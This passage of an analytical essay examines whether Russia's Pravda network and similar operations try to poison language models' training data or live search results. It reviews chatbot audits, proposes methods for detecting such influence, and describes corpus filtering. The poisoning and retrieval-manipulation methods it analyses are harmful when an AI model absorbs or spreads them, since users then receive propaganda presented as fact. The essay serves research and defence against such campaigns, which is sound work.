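Four days earlier, in its article on sanctions, DFRLab had described the same network as a way to get banned Russian media to people in the EU, without mentioning language models. The two accounts are compatible, but together they don't support the idea that the network is aimed mainly at machines.

*TildeOpen LLM* goes further, describing flooding training data "rather than reaching human readers" as the network's "apparent primary objective". It cites the American Sunlight Project and the watchdog NewsGuard, so this claim isn't an independent finding, and the paper omits the two explanations that involve human readers. It also states that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone. The American Sunlight Project's figure was a yearly rate projected from a few days in January and February 2025. CheckFirst's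 dataset, which goes back to mid-2023, had reached only 3.7 million articles by April 2025.

Other researchers treat the claim as unproven. Kurek, Bonilla and colleagues write in *The Pravda Network and its Impacts on Large Language Models* that analysts "hypothesize" it. They designed an audit that gives chatbots up to 10,000 prompts based on the network's headlines, which tests live search rather than the operators' purpose. In *Manufacturing Pravda*, a presentation for the Bulgarian think tank Center for the Study of Democracy, Georgiev (2025) calls the manipulation "suspected" and lists search engines and social media as targets alongside language models. The Council of the European Union's reasons for sanctioning Shevchenko mention pro-Russian content that targets Western countries, but not AI.

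None of the published investigations quotes Shevchenko or anyone else at TigerWeb about whether the network is aimed at training data. Euromaidan Press's article on the network quotes John Mark Dougan about changing "worldwide AI", but according to NewsGuard, Dougan runs a separate group of about 300 websites.

The evidence makes it plausible that the operators came to see language models as one audience among several. It doesn't establish that they built the network for models, and it gives almost no reason to think they preferred training data to live search as a target. Most signs that they were interested in machines concern search engines.

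An internal document would be better evidence than any further study of the sites. Such documents exist for another Russian operator, the Social Design Agency. Its published plan for the 2024 American election listed only human audiences, but a later plan includes machines. Zaikova, summarizing a *Bloomberg* report for the Ukrainian outlet Babel, writes that 73 internal documents from 2023 to 2026 describe a "Project 2026" to launch imitation encyclopedias, news outlets and think tanks that would promote Russian narratives in search engines and language models. This makes the same motive more believable for the Pravda network, but it isn't evidence of what TigerWeb or its clients wanted.

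The most useful document about the Pravda network would be a contract or progress report that states how the operators, or whoever pays them, measure success. A target for the number of articles published would explain the volume and the broken pages without any interest in AI. A target for citations in chatbot answers would suggest that the network is aimed at live search. To show that it is aimed at training data, the document would have to mention something specific to training, such as getting pages into Common Crawl or changing what a model writes with web search switched off.

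## What tests of chatbots can and cannot show

No published document shows whether the Pravda network's operators wanted to influence AI models, but anyone can test whether chatbots repeat the network's claims. Auditors testing chatbots on pro-Russian claims report very different results. In one study the chatbots supported false claims in 5% of their answers, and in another they repeated such claims in about 70%. Much of the difference comes from the questions and the scoring. Nearly all the tests let the chatbots search the web, so the results show little about what the models learned in training.

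### One answer in three, or one in twenty

The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard's test of ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. According to Gizmodo's *Russia Is ‘Grooming’ Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*, the chatbots debunked the claims 48% of the time and gave no real answer 18% of the time. NewsGuard had found at least 207 false claims on the network, so the test covered only a small share of them (Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*).

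Ridl, a website about Russian politics, puts the total at 450 answers, of which 56 linked directly to the network's articles. About 150 answers repeated a false claim, so at least 95 of those had no such link. The network copies its material from other outlets, so the chatbots may have found the claims there.

A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran their own test from Manchester and Bern. They entered 13 English prompts into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times per chatbot in each city, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers did both, using a Pravda link to support the claim.

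One might expect the gap between 33% and 5% to come from easier questions. Three of the 13 prompts were about broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked. But five came from NewsGuard's own report, and another five closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites. Each prompt produced 32 answers, so NewsGuard's five produced 160. Even if all 21 bad answers had come from those five prompts, the rate would be

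21 / 160 ≈ 13%

which is still far below 33%. Easier questions therefore can't explain the whole gap.

Scoring probably explains some of the rest. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer against a chatbot only if it confirmed the false claim. They criticise NewsGuard for also counting answers that mentioned a claim but flagged it as disinformation, and for not publishing its full set of prompts. The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* adds that NewsGuard told a Swiss newspaper it had worded prompts so that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots, and some of the additional ones may have done worse. It published its results on 6 March, more than six weeks before the second test, so developers had time to fix the problems it described.

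The two studies' results are much closer on how often chatbots cited the network. NewsGuard found links to it in 56 of 450 answers, or 12%. In the later study, all 34 citations came from the 320 answers to the ten narrow prompts, a rate of 11%.

An average for all chatbots hides large differences between them. Copilot gave nearly all the answers that cited Pravda sites, citing them in roughly three in ten of its answers, but Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Citation counts are therefore a poor measure of how often a chatbot endorses the network's claims, which has to be judged by reading its answers.

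### Data voids and grooming as explanations

Alyukov and colleagues argue that their results reflect data voids, subjects with little reliable coverage, rather than grooming. If grooming had worked, they reason, chatbots would have cited Pravda sites in response to every type of prompt. Only narrow prompts produced such citations, and the three broad ones produced none in 96 answers.

That would be true of a campaign strong enough to compete with reliable coverage of major subjects. But a campaign aimed at data voids would produce the pattern that the team found, with citations on obscure subjects and none on well-covered ones. The strength of the evidence can be written as the ratio

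P(only obscure citations | campaign aimed at data voids) / P(only obscure citations | no such campaign)

Both probabilities are high, so the ratio is close to 1 and the result hardly favours either explanation.

Both explanations could be true of the same answer, because a data void can explain why a chatbot used a page, whereas grooming is a claim about why somebody published it.

The team acknowledges that a campaign could target data voids but doubts that the Pravda network does. The network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and the team would expect a campaign aimed at voids to be more selective. This is a reasonable argument against careful targeting, but an operator who copies everything will also fill any void that the copied stories happen to cover.

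Comparing the network with its sources would be a better test. Suppose a fifth of the stories from TASS and the network's other main sources concern events that no reputable outlet covers. A simple aggregator should have about the same share. If half the stories on the Pravda sites were of this kind, or if the network translated them into more languages than the rest, somebody would appear to be choosing them.

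The study is more useful as evidence of how little the network had achieved by April 2025. The four chatbots never cited the network on subjects that reputable media had covered. This doesn't rule out a deliberate campaign, since deliberate campaigns can fail. The team also defines grooming as spreading disinformation in the expectation that it will enter training data, but they tested ordinary chatbots with web search, and such tests can't show where a model learned something.

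### Latvia's 2026 election

The largest of these audits used more ordinary questions. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, covers 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI Overviews. *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), an article on Propastop, an Estonian blog about propaganda, gives further details. The researchers asked 54 questions in Latvian, Russian and English over ten weeks, before and after Latvia's parliamentary election on 3 October. The subjects included voting procedures, candidates, history, minority rights and security. On average, each assistant answered each question about 28 times in each language.

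| Language of the question | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owns |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

Russian-language answers cited such sources more often than Latvian ones on 52 of the 54 questions. The broader measure depends on the researchers' judgement of who is under a state's influence. For example, the source the assistants cited most was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the researchers assessed as following Kremlin narratives. Someone who disagreed about bb.lv would get lower figures, but the difference between languages doesn't depend on such judgements, since it is proportionally even larger when only state-owned sources count.

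An answer that cites a state source can still be accurate. Claude described Latvia's electoral system using material from Russia's Central Election Commission, although Latvian officials publish the same information. Answers to questions with checkable facts were mostly accurate. But the assistants seldom warned readers about the sources. Only 5.4% of answers that cited the most common hostile state media identified them as such.

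The Pravda network supplied 1% of the citations of hostile sources. The assistants cited openly Russian sources, such as Sputnik, the foreign ministry and state foundations, far more often. The network therefore explains little of what Russian-speaking voters in Latvia saw, whatever its operators intended.

Data voids don't explain the results well either. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found hostile sources most often on well-documented subjects. When asked whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers, the assistants cited such sources in as many as 80% of answers. But a subject can be well documented in Latvian and English while reliable Russian-language pages are scarce. To check this, an auditor would have to count the reliable pages in each language for each question.

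The team had run a similar study during Sweden's parliamentary election, with 13,476 answers in five languages. Hostile-state sources appeared in 20.9% of Russian-language answers and 0.1% of Swedish ones. The figures for Arabic and Somali were below 1%, so the problem isn't common to all minority languages. It seems to come from what Russian-language search returns, and Latvia's own Russian-language media may account for the higher figure there.

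Samokhodskyi, in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, describes a much smaller test with a compatible result. The test put seven questions about well-documented facts of the war in Ukraine to six Western, Russian and Chinese models. The language of the question affected how likely an answer was to contain propaganda.

### Why there was no rise before the vote

In Latvia, the assistants didn't cite hostile-state sources more often as the election approached. This is evidence against a successful campaign timed for the vote. Such a campaign would probably have published more in the preceding weeks, and since live search can find a new page within hours, its pages should have appeared in more and more answers.

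The result isn't conclusive, because a change in one assistant could have hidden a rise in the others. Propastop reports that Claude almost completely stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti shortly before the election, possibly because Anthropic had changed its search or filtering. Separate trends for each assistant would show whether Claude's drop affected the overall result.

Slow seeding of training data wouldn't cause a rise before an election, because new text can't have an effect until a later model is trained on it. Text published years earlier would affect the answers in every week of the study, unless a developer replaced the model partway through. An auditor should therefore expect a flat trend whether someone had slowly seeded the data or nobody had tried to influence the models. Counting citations would also miss the effect, because a model can repeat what it learned in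 training without citing a page.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the differences between languages came mainly from how the assistants retrieve sources, rather than from coordinated interference. Gemini cited hostile sources in 57.5% of its Russian-language answers, Claude in 41.4%, Google's AI Overviews in 20% and OpenAI's service in 16.8%. All four had access to much the same web, so the companies' choices matter. But the differences between assistants are weaker evidence against interference, since a campaign could succeed with one search system and fail with another.

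### Audits that chose hard questions

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a group that analyses disinformation on news sites, looked for subjects on which chatbots were likely to fail. It built its questions from claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets don't cover. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%.

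These totals include answers that included warnings to the reader. One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. In the answer GDI quotes, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence of a Russian takeover to presenting it as fact.

When Mistral repeated a claim, it stated it as fact 48% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude. As a share of all 128 answers, this gives

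Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 34%
Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 20%

The two models look equally bad on GDI's main measure, but Mistral is clearly worse on this one. The same answers can score either about 70% or less than half that, depending on whether a warning counts. The dispute over NewsGuard's 33% is about the same scoring choice.

Carl Miller and colleagues at Demos, a British think tank, tested five models on claims from another Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sham human-rights group that Yevgeny Prigozhin set up. According to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), they took 50 "lurid" claims from ten of the foundation's articles, such as one that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers' bodies in meat products, and questioned the models in English, French and German. The models endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically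 or treated them as part of a legitimate debate in 16.6% of answers, and rejected or debunked them in 52%. In another 30.9%, they discussed the subject without mentioning that the foundation was under sanctions.

OpenAI objected that Demos had tested GPT-4.1 Mini, a model that was available only to developers and has since been retired. Mistral also distinguished the raw model in the study from its consumer product. The results may therefore not match what people see when they use a chatbot.

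ISD's test is useful because it included neutral questions. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) compared neutral, biased and "malicious" questions on five subjects related to the war. For example, a neutral question asked how European states support Ukrainian refugees, while a malicious one requested sources about refugees plotting terrorist attacks. ISD put 15 questions to four chatbots in five languages, for 300 answers in total. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to malicious ones.

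Only two links in the ISD test led to the Pravda network. The language of the question made little difference, but all five languages were Western European. The Latvian study found its largest effect in Russian, which ISD didn't test.

| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez for NewsGuard | 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network | Answers that repeated the claim | 33% |
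| Alyukov and colleagues | Ten narrow prompts and three broad ones | Answers that supported a false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas for ISD | Equal numbers of neutral, biased and malicious questions | Answers citing Russian state-attributed sources | 18% |
| Demos, as reported by Nilsson-Julien | 50 extreme claims from one operation | Answers that endorsed the claim, repeated it uncritically or treated it as legitimate | 16.6% |
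| GDI | Claims with no mainstream coverage | Answers that repeated the claim, with or without a warning | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 54 questions related to an election | Answers citing hostile-state sources | 4.0% to 34.6%, depending on language |

NewsGuard, GDI and Demos chose claims that were likely to produce bad answers, as did Alyukov and colleagues for ten of their 13 prompts. Two-thirds of ISD's questions were loaded. Testing this way is good for finding weaknesses, but the percentages don't estimate how often an ordinary user gets a bad answer. The Latvian study comes closer to ordinary use, although the researchers also chose the questions, and it measured citations rather than falsehoods.

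Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots directly for news from RT, Sputnik and other outlets under EU sanctions. Three produced full summaries with links and quotations, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026). The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, identifies these as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Gemini and Mistral's chatbot provided the news after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused. This tests compliance with sanctions, and a chatbot that summarises RT on request hasn't necessarily absorbed RT's views.

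*New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda spread by Europe’s flagship AI* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a larger test, in which the Institute of the Estonian Language asked 60 models 75 questions in three languages. The institute scored answers from 1, for amplifying false or misleading claims, to 5, for a balanced response. All four Mistral models scored below 40% for detecting Kremlin lines. The article also reports that in NewsGuard's April 2026 test, Mistral's chatbot repeated false claims 50% of the time in English and 56.6% in French. NewsGuard considers the Pravda network the likely cause, but its test included claims about Iran and China, and a high failure rate doesn't show where a chatbot found a claim.

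### Why these results are mostly about live search

Most of these audits used chatbots that search the web, and several counted the pages the chatbots cited. A citation usually identifies a page the chatbot found while answering. Some questions were also about events too recent for the models to have learned about in training. For example, the claim about Volnoye dates from July 2026, so a model whose training data ended earlier could only have found it through search.

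The auditors' own descriptions fit this. Sadeghi and Blachez refer to chatbots' "retrieved data". In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026) describes the Demos study as evidence that adversaries can manipulate what models retrieve, which he distinguishes from attacking training data. Kurek and colleagues also test live search. They vary whether a prompt uses a Pravda article's original headline or a reworded one, and whether its tone is sceptical. Comparing the two headline versions could show whether a chatbot finds the network only when a user repeats its wording.

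Training can still affect an answer when search is on, because the model writes the search queries and chooses which pages to rely on. It may also repeat something from memory and then find a page to cite. flyingpenguin makes this objection to the Demos study, arguing that the study never checked whether the models had learned the foundation's claims in training.

The same post challenges Demos's evidence that the foundation was targeting machines. Miller reports that 98% of the pages Demos examined gave AI crawlers unlimited permission to extract text. According to flyingpenguin, this permission is a tag that a standard WordPress plugin adds automatically, and Demos's own website has it too. If so, the tag is almost no evidence of intent.

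GDI tried blocking sources, which can help separate the routes. With a list of 191 sites blocked, those sites appeared in the search results for one of 34 answers from Claude, compared with 30 without the list. The number of answers agreeing with the false claim hardly changed (10 and 13). The claims may have reached Claude through other sites that repeated them, or from its training, but the sample is too small to show that blocking had no effect. GDI also found that Claude sometimes searched without citing sources, so an auditor who only counts links can miss sources the model used.

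### An audit that would isolate training

To find out whether a campaign changed a model through training, an auditor would turn off search and then compare base models from before and after the campaign. Base models don't reliably answer questions, but the auditor can use Graf and colleagues' method and compare the probabilities each model assigns to two sentences, one with the campaign's claim and one without. Repeating the test on the tuned chatbot would show whether any change survived tuning.

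A newer model will differ from an older one for many reasons, including its size, its filters and everything else published in the meantime. The auditor therefore also needs control claims, which are similar to the campaign's claims but which the campaign didn't promote. The estimated effect is

(target after − target before) − (control after − control before)

where each term is the percentage of claims for which the model prefers the false version. Suppose an older model prefers it for 10% of both the target and control claims, and a newer one for 18% of the targets and 13% of the controls. The estimate would be (18 − 10) − (13 − 10) = 5 percentage points. Looking only at the target claims would have given 8.

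Good controls for the Pravda network would be hard to find because it copies so much of what other pro-Russian outlets publish. An auditor could instead match claims by how often RT and TASS covered them, then compare those the network repeated thousands of times with those it carried only once or twice. Translation errors such as "The Column" for Catherine Colonna might also help, because the original Russian articles wouldn't contain them. If a base model completed many passages containing such errors word for word, it would probably have learned them from the network or a copy of its pages rather than from the network's sources. Other sites that use the same translation software might make some of the same errors, so the auditor would have to check how common each one is.

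The questions should have the same meaning in every language, and native speakers should check them, because a translation can make a question more leading. The languages could include Russian, English and a smaller language in which the network publishes heavily, such as Serbian. If training on the network's text has an effect, it should be larger in languages where that text makes up more of the model's training data on the subject.

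The audit would also need many different claims. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 8%, a simple comparison needs about 1,060 independent answers from each model. Asking 13 questions 80 times each would produce almost that many, but the answers wouldn't be independent, since a model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again.

Instead of comparing different generations of models, researchers could train two small models on the same web crawls, removing the network's pages from one model's data. This would isolate the effect of those pages, although the result might not apply to a much larger commercial model. FineWeb could supply the crawls, since Li and colleagues note that its filtering is fully reproducible and that its English text is sorted by crawl date, up to mid-2025. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a model whose developers excluded the network's domains,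 but they also removed other sites and whole topics from its Russian text, so that model can't show the effect of the network's pages alone.

Some published work already examines training rather than search, including Waight and colleagues' comparison of Chinese and English answers and DFRLab's memorisation tests. Neither compares models from before and after a campaign. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) comes close to another part of the design. Kamińska and Klynina gave four open-weight models identical prompts about ten disputed wartime narratives, in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The models were Google's Gemma 3 and three versions adapted from it by other developers, two for Ukrainian and one for Russian.

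Surprisingly, a version adapted for Ukrainian resisted Russian disinformation least when questioned in Russian, while the version adapted for Russian rejected it most strongly. Kamińska and Klynina conclude that the mix of training text, the languages it covers and the format of the prompt matter more than which community a model is meant for. Their results are also a reason to test base models, since later training can change answers in a direction its purpose wouldn't suggest. All four models share the same parent model, so the study can't show what a campaign did to the original training corpus. But Google has published base versions of several generations of Gemma, and an auditor could test an older and a newer one with the same narratives.

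## Weighing the rival explanations and deciding what to do

An audit of base models could show that a campaign's text had changed a model, but not that anyone wanted the change, because a newspaper written for its own subscribers can change a model too. To judge what a publisher wanted, an auditor has to compare explanations by what each one predicts.

Four explanations cover most suspected cases:

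- Overflow: a state-controlled press writes for its own citizens, and crawlers collect the text.
- Search: a campaign wants people to read its pages and uses search engines to reach them.
- Live retrieval: a campaign wants chatbots to find its pages while they answer a question.
- Training: a campaign wants its text in the corpora from which future models learn.

### What each explanation predicts

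| | Overflow | Search | Live retrieval | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Follows domestic news and politics, whatever happens in AI | Bursts before elections and during breaking news | The same bursts, but growing once chatbots could search the web | Steady output over years, because the publisher can't know when a developer will collect it |
| Placement | The outlet's own site, and papers that must carry its text | Pages that rank well, with links from other sites | Pages that answer likely questions, and sources that chatbots often cite | Sites that crawlers visit often, with many reworded copies |
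| Language | The language of the country's citizens | The languages of the voters it wants to reach | The languages those people use with chatbots | Any language, especially one with little other text |
| Human audience | Large, and mostly at home | Wanted, so the operators try to fix low traffic | Needed for the answers but not for the pages | Not needed |
| Reaction to crawler changes | None | Responds to changes in search rankings | Restores access for search crawlers such as OAI-SearchBot | Restores access for training crawlers such as GPTBot |
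| Effect with search off | Remains if the text is plentiful | Little, and only by accident | Little, and only by accident | Remains in models trained after publication, if the campaign worked |

Several rows separate the explanations poorly. A burst of pages before an election fits a campaign aimed at voters who use search engines as well as it fits one aimed at chatbots that use them. Language mainly helps rule out overflow, since a national newspaper has little reason to publish in languages its readers don't speak.

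The last two rows are more useful together. If a leaning remains with search off, the likely explanations are overflow and training. A publisher who wants to be in the corpus has a reason to respond when GPTBot can't read its pages, unlike a newspaper written for subscribers. An auditor who found both a lasting effect and a quick response to a training block would therefore have good evidence of a campaign aimed at training data. A lasting effect alone doesn't show that training was the aim, because pages written for live search can end up in a corpus by accident. Nor does the lack of one rule out a training campaign, since the campaign may have failed.

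Reactions are hard to observe, though. The auditor would need dated copies of a site's robots.txt file, page code and domain names, and the same records for similar ordinary sites. They would also need a change that affected only one route, such as a developer blocking a domain for training but still allowing it in search. Developers rarely announce such blocks, and a publisher who doesn't notice one can't react to it, so a lack of reaction is only weak evidence of innocence.

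The table also leaves out the contractor who publishes for volume alone. Like a training campaign, this contractor doesn't need readers and has no reason to fix broken pages. The two should respond differently when the money stops or when crawlers lose access, because the contractor cares about being paid but probably not about whether crawlers can reach the pages.

### Comparing before and after

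Auditors can test for an effect by comparing chatbots' answers before and after a dated event. Suppose a ministry hires a firm on 1 March to promote its claim to a disputed river, and the firm publishes only in English and Serbian. Before and after that date, the auditor asks chatbots about the river and about a similar dispute that the firm ignores, in English, Serbian and Finnish. If the answers move towards the ministry's claim only for the river, and only in English and Serbian, a general change in the chatbots can't easily explain the shift.

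For live search, the auditor could ask every day from February to April. Comparing older and newer base models applies the same method to training.

Economists call it difference-in-differences. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, applied it within a single training run. They define memorisation as the effect that training on a text has on the model's ability to predict that same text:

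τ = Y_c(x; g) − Y_c(x; ∞)

Here Y_c is the log-probability that checkpoint c, a copy of the model saved partway through training, gives to text x. The step at which the model trained on x is g, and ∞ means it never did. Nobody can observe the second term for a text the model has seen, so the team estimated it from texts held out of training. The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that if the model had not trained on the texts it saw, its performance on them would have changed by the same amount as its performance on the held-out texts. It also assumes no anticipation, meaning that training on a text has no effect before it happens.

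The team tested the method on Pythia, a family of open models. Larger models memorised text more strongly and for longer, and the trends in their memorisation could be predicted from smaller models. A developer with saved checkpoints and a record of the training order could apply the same method to suspect pages without training a second model. The result would show how well the model had learned the wording of those pages, but not whether it believed their claims.

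Both assumptions may not hold in real campaigns. Campaigns often start because of a war or an election, which also changes what everyone else writes about the subject. Even without a campaign, answers about the first river might have shifted in March if the dispute had intensified that month. Copying is a problem for the second assumption. The Pravda network reprints articles from TASS and RT, so a model may have learned a passage from the original before it trained on the network's copy.

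A developer could avoid the first problem by randomly choosing which text to train the model on. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) uses a random split of Wikipedia articles between training and test sets to estimate how giving Wikipedia extra weight affects memorisation. Because the split is random, other differences between the two groups of articles should even out. According to the paper, however, training on one document can affect how well a model memorises another. This matters a great deal for propaganda. If a developer removed a random half of the pages that repeat a claim, the model could still learn the claim from the other half, and the pages would wrongly appear to have no effect. It would be better to choose claims at random and remove every page that repeats any of them.

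### Languages and rival outlets as controls

An auditor without access to training can hold the outlets constant and change the language. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) did this for AI systems' citations of news outlets. Within the same group of outlets, state-controlled media received 16.7% of the citations when users asked in a country's own language and 6.0% when they asked in English. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English.

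The study also compared state-controlled outlets with commercial ones that had the same share of web traffic, using 2,961 citations in 16 countries. In the national language, AI systems cited the state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often. The state-controlled outlets' citations were almost exactly in line with their traffic, at 1.01 times their share, while the commercial outlets received only 0.61 times theirs. The gap is therefore not a sign that the state outlets had found a way to attract chatbots. Paywalls, blocked crawlers or a preference for official sources could explain why the commercial outlets were cited so little, without any campaign by a state.

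Control languages can also be contaminated. Waight and colleagues found that scripted Chinese news affected a model's answers in Japanese, so Japanese would be a poor control for a campaign in Chinese. A distant language is safer, though its speakers may have read different news.

Changes in measurement can look like changes in the world. When independent outlets block crawlers, controlled outlets' share of state-media pages can jump, as happened in the English crawls after mid-2024. A company can also change its search system in the middle of a study. In 2025, the ratings database State Media Monitor changed its label for the US Agency for Global Media from independent to controlled. If Li and colleagues had used each year's own labels, the controlled share of American state-media pages in English would have jumped from zero to more than half because of the relabeling alone.

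Even a perfect comparison measures only an effect. In Latvia, the lack of a rise before the election is evidence against a successful campaign timed for the vote, but we can infer little from it about what anyone attempted.

### An invented example of weighing the evidence

An auditor can use Bayes' theorem to combine clues about purpose. The auditor gives each explanation a starting probability, multiplies it by the probability of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, and rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

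Every number in this example is invented. An auditor is studying a network of copied news sites and has already ruled out overflow. Before looking at the sites, the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the operators are targeting training data, a 40% chance that they are targeting search engines or live retrieval, and a 40% chance that they publish for volume alone.

The auditor then finds that the pages are almost unusable and that hardly anyone reads them. This is very likely if the target is training data (0.9), and nearly as likely if a contractor only wants volume (0.8). It is less likely if the operators want search traffic, but operators often fail to get what they want, so the auditor makes it 0.6. The probability of a training campaign becomes

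(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.74 ≈ 24%

Later, someone leaks a reliable internal document that names training data as the target. Even if the operators are targeting training data, the chance of seeing such a document is only 0.3, because most never become public. But the chance is far lower under the other explanations.

| Explanation | At the start | Chance of such pages | After the pages | Chance of such a document | After the document |
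|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20% | 0.9 | 24% | 0.3 | 84% |
| Search or live retrieval | 40% | 0.6 | 32% | 0.03 | 11% |
| Volume for its own sake | 40% | 0.8 | 43% | 0.01 | 5% |

The pages raise the probability by only four points because a contractor's pages would look much the same. Nearly all of the increase comes from the document, which would have raised the probability from 20% to 79% on its own.

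The answer depends on the starting probabilities, and people can reasonably disagree about those. A sceptic who initially gave the training explanation only 5%, and split the rest equally among the other explanations, would reach 52% after the same evidence. The document's reliability matters just as much. If a forger or a boastful contractor would produce such a document one time in ten even when training data weren't the target, the 0.03 and 0.01 both become 0.1, and the final figure falls from 84% to 49%.

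Real documents are also less specific than the invented one. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, describe the Social Design Agency's leaked plans for reference sites and phony think tanks meant to capture search traffic and influence chatbots. The plans are strong evidence that machines were among the intended readers, but much weaker evidence that the agency was targeting training rather than live retrieval, because an imitation encyclopedia could serve both purposes and the company has a record of inflating its importance.

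### Clues that share a cause

The 24% figure comes from counting the unusable, unread pages as one clue. The auditor could easily count the missing search box, the broken scrolling, the overlapping pictures, the low traffic and the short visits as five clues instead. Multiplying by 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 for each of the five would raise the probability of a training campaign to 42%, and ten such clues would raise it to 61%, although the auditor would have learned hardly anything new.

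For two clues A and B under an explanation H, the correct calculation is

P(A and B | H) = P(A | H) × P(B | A, H)

The second term is the probability of B once A is known. If one careless template produced both the missing search box and the broken scrolling, anyone who has seen the first should expect the second, whoever the intended readers were. The term is then close to 1 under every explanation, so B does almost nothing to favor one over another. Low traffic is partly caused by bad pages, so it adds a little evidence, but much less than an independent finding would.

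The same caution applies to copies and citations. If one script built 97 sites, a fault that appears on all of them counts as a single piece of evidence about the script. Several reports that a network targets language models count as one finding if they all rely on the same earlier investigation. Smith and colleagues discuss a related problem with attributions that investigators take from others. Social media platforms, for example, may name the operator of a network they have removed without publishing the technical data behind the decision, so a later investigator can't tell whether their own evidence is independent of the platform's.

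### When a campaign looks like ordinary publishing

All of these methods depend on a campaign leaving traces that an ordinary publisher wouldn't. A competent operator can avoid most of these traces by writing clear pages for a plausible audience and publishing at a normal rate.

*Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which real people post a message from their own verified accounts after an AI system rewords it for each of them, so that the posts mimic "organic linguistic diversity". Software that looks for near-duplicates will miss these posts, and checks for fake accounts will pass them because the accounts are real. The paper suggests that a long campaign of this kind could gradually bias the models that learn from public text. An auditor who proved that somebody had organised the posts might still have found only a lawful political campaign whose members believed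 what they posted.

A government with a controlled press has an easier option, which is to change nothing. Its newspapers already publish large amounts of consistent text, free to read and open to crawlers. If officials keep funding them partly because the text influences chatbots, the influence has become deliberate, but every page is the same as before. For the published text, therefore,

P(pages | kept partly for the effect on models) / P(pages | kept only for citizens) = 1

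A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and collecting more pages won't help. Waight and colleagues warn that states now have stronger incentives to try to shape models through media control. That is a reason to raise the starting probability of deliberate influence for future years, but it isn't evidence about any particular ministry.

An auditor who can see only the text and its effects therefore can't tell whether a state press is deliberately shaping what models believe, or when an incidental effect became a wanted one. They also can't estimate how common deliberate campaigns are, because the known cases are the ones that were clumsy, legally disclosed or leaked, and nobody knows how many others there may be. Only evidence from inside the government, such as a budget review or a witness, could settle these questions.

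An auditor can still establish that a state controls an outlet, that its text is in a corpus, and that such text changes a model's answers. Sometimes a text's intended audience is easier to identify than its author. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a coordinated network of fake local news sites covering political races in 14 American states. Researchers concluded that the network's purpose was to train chatbots to favour certain candidates, but the article attributes it only to "someone". "Train" may be the wrong word, because the article appeared less than three weeks before the midterm elections. New pages could have reached voters before the vote through live search, but were unlikely to do so through a newly trained model.

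### Filtering without a verdict on intent

A developer can decide what to put in a corpus without settling which explanation is right. The clearest example is TildeOpen, the Latvian company Tilde's 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. Its March 2026 paper, *TildeOpen LLM*, describes two filters with different justifications.

The first filter removed whole domains, including outlets under EU sanctions and the Pravda network. The developers present compliance with the sanctions as a legal obligation, "not a research decision or an editorial choice". The second, the topic filter, removed Russian-language text on geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects.

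Their main reason for the second filter is the law. Since March 2022, people in Russia who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine have faced up to 15 years in prison, and a December 2022 law widened the restrictions on what people can publish about LGBT rights. Most Russian-language web text comes from inside Russia, so a corpus of it will contain far more of the permitted view on these subjects than of any other. This argument applies to a sincere blogger's page as well as a ministry's, whatever either intended.

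The filter is crude, and the developers accept that it may lose social and cultural nuance from sources such as forums. Removing most Russian text on the war could also create a data void in the corpus, leaving less text to counter any propaganda that got past the filter. Nobody knows whether this happened, because the developers couldn't afford to train a second model without the filter and haven't tested the finished one for political bias.

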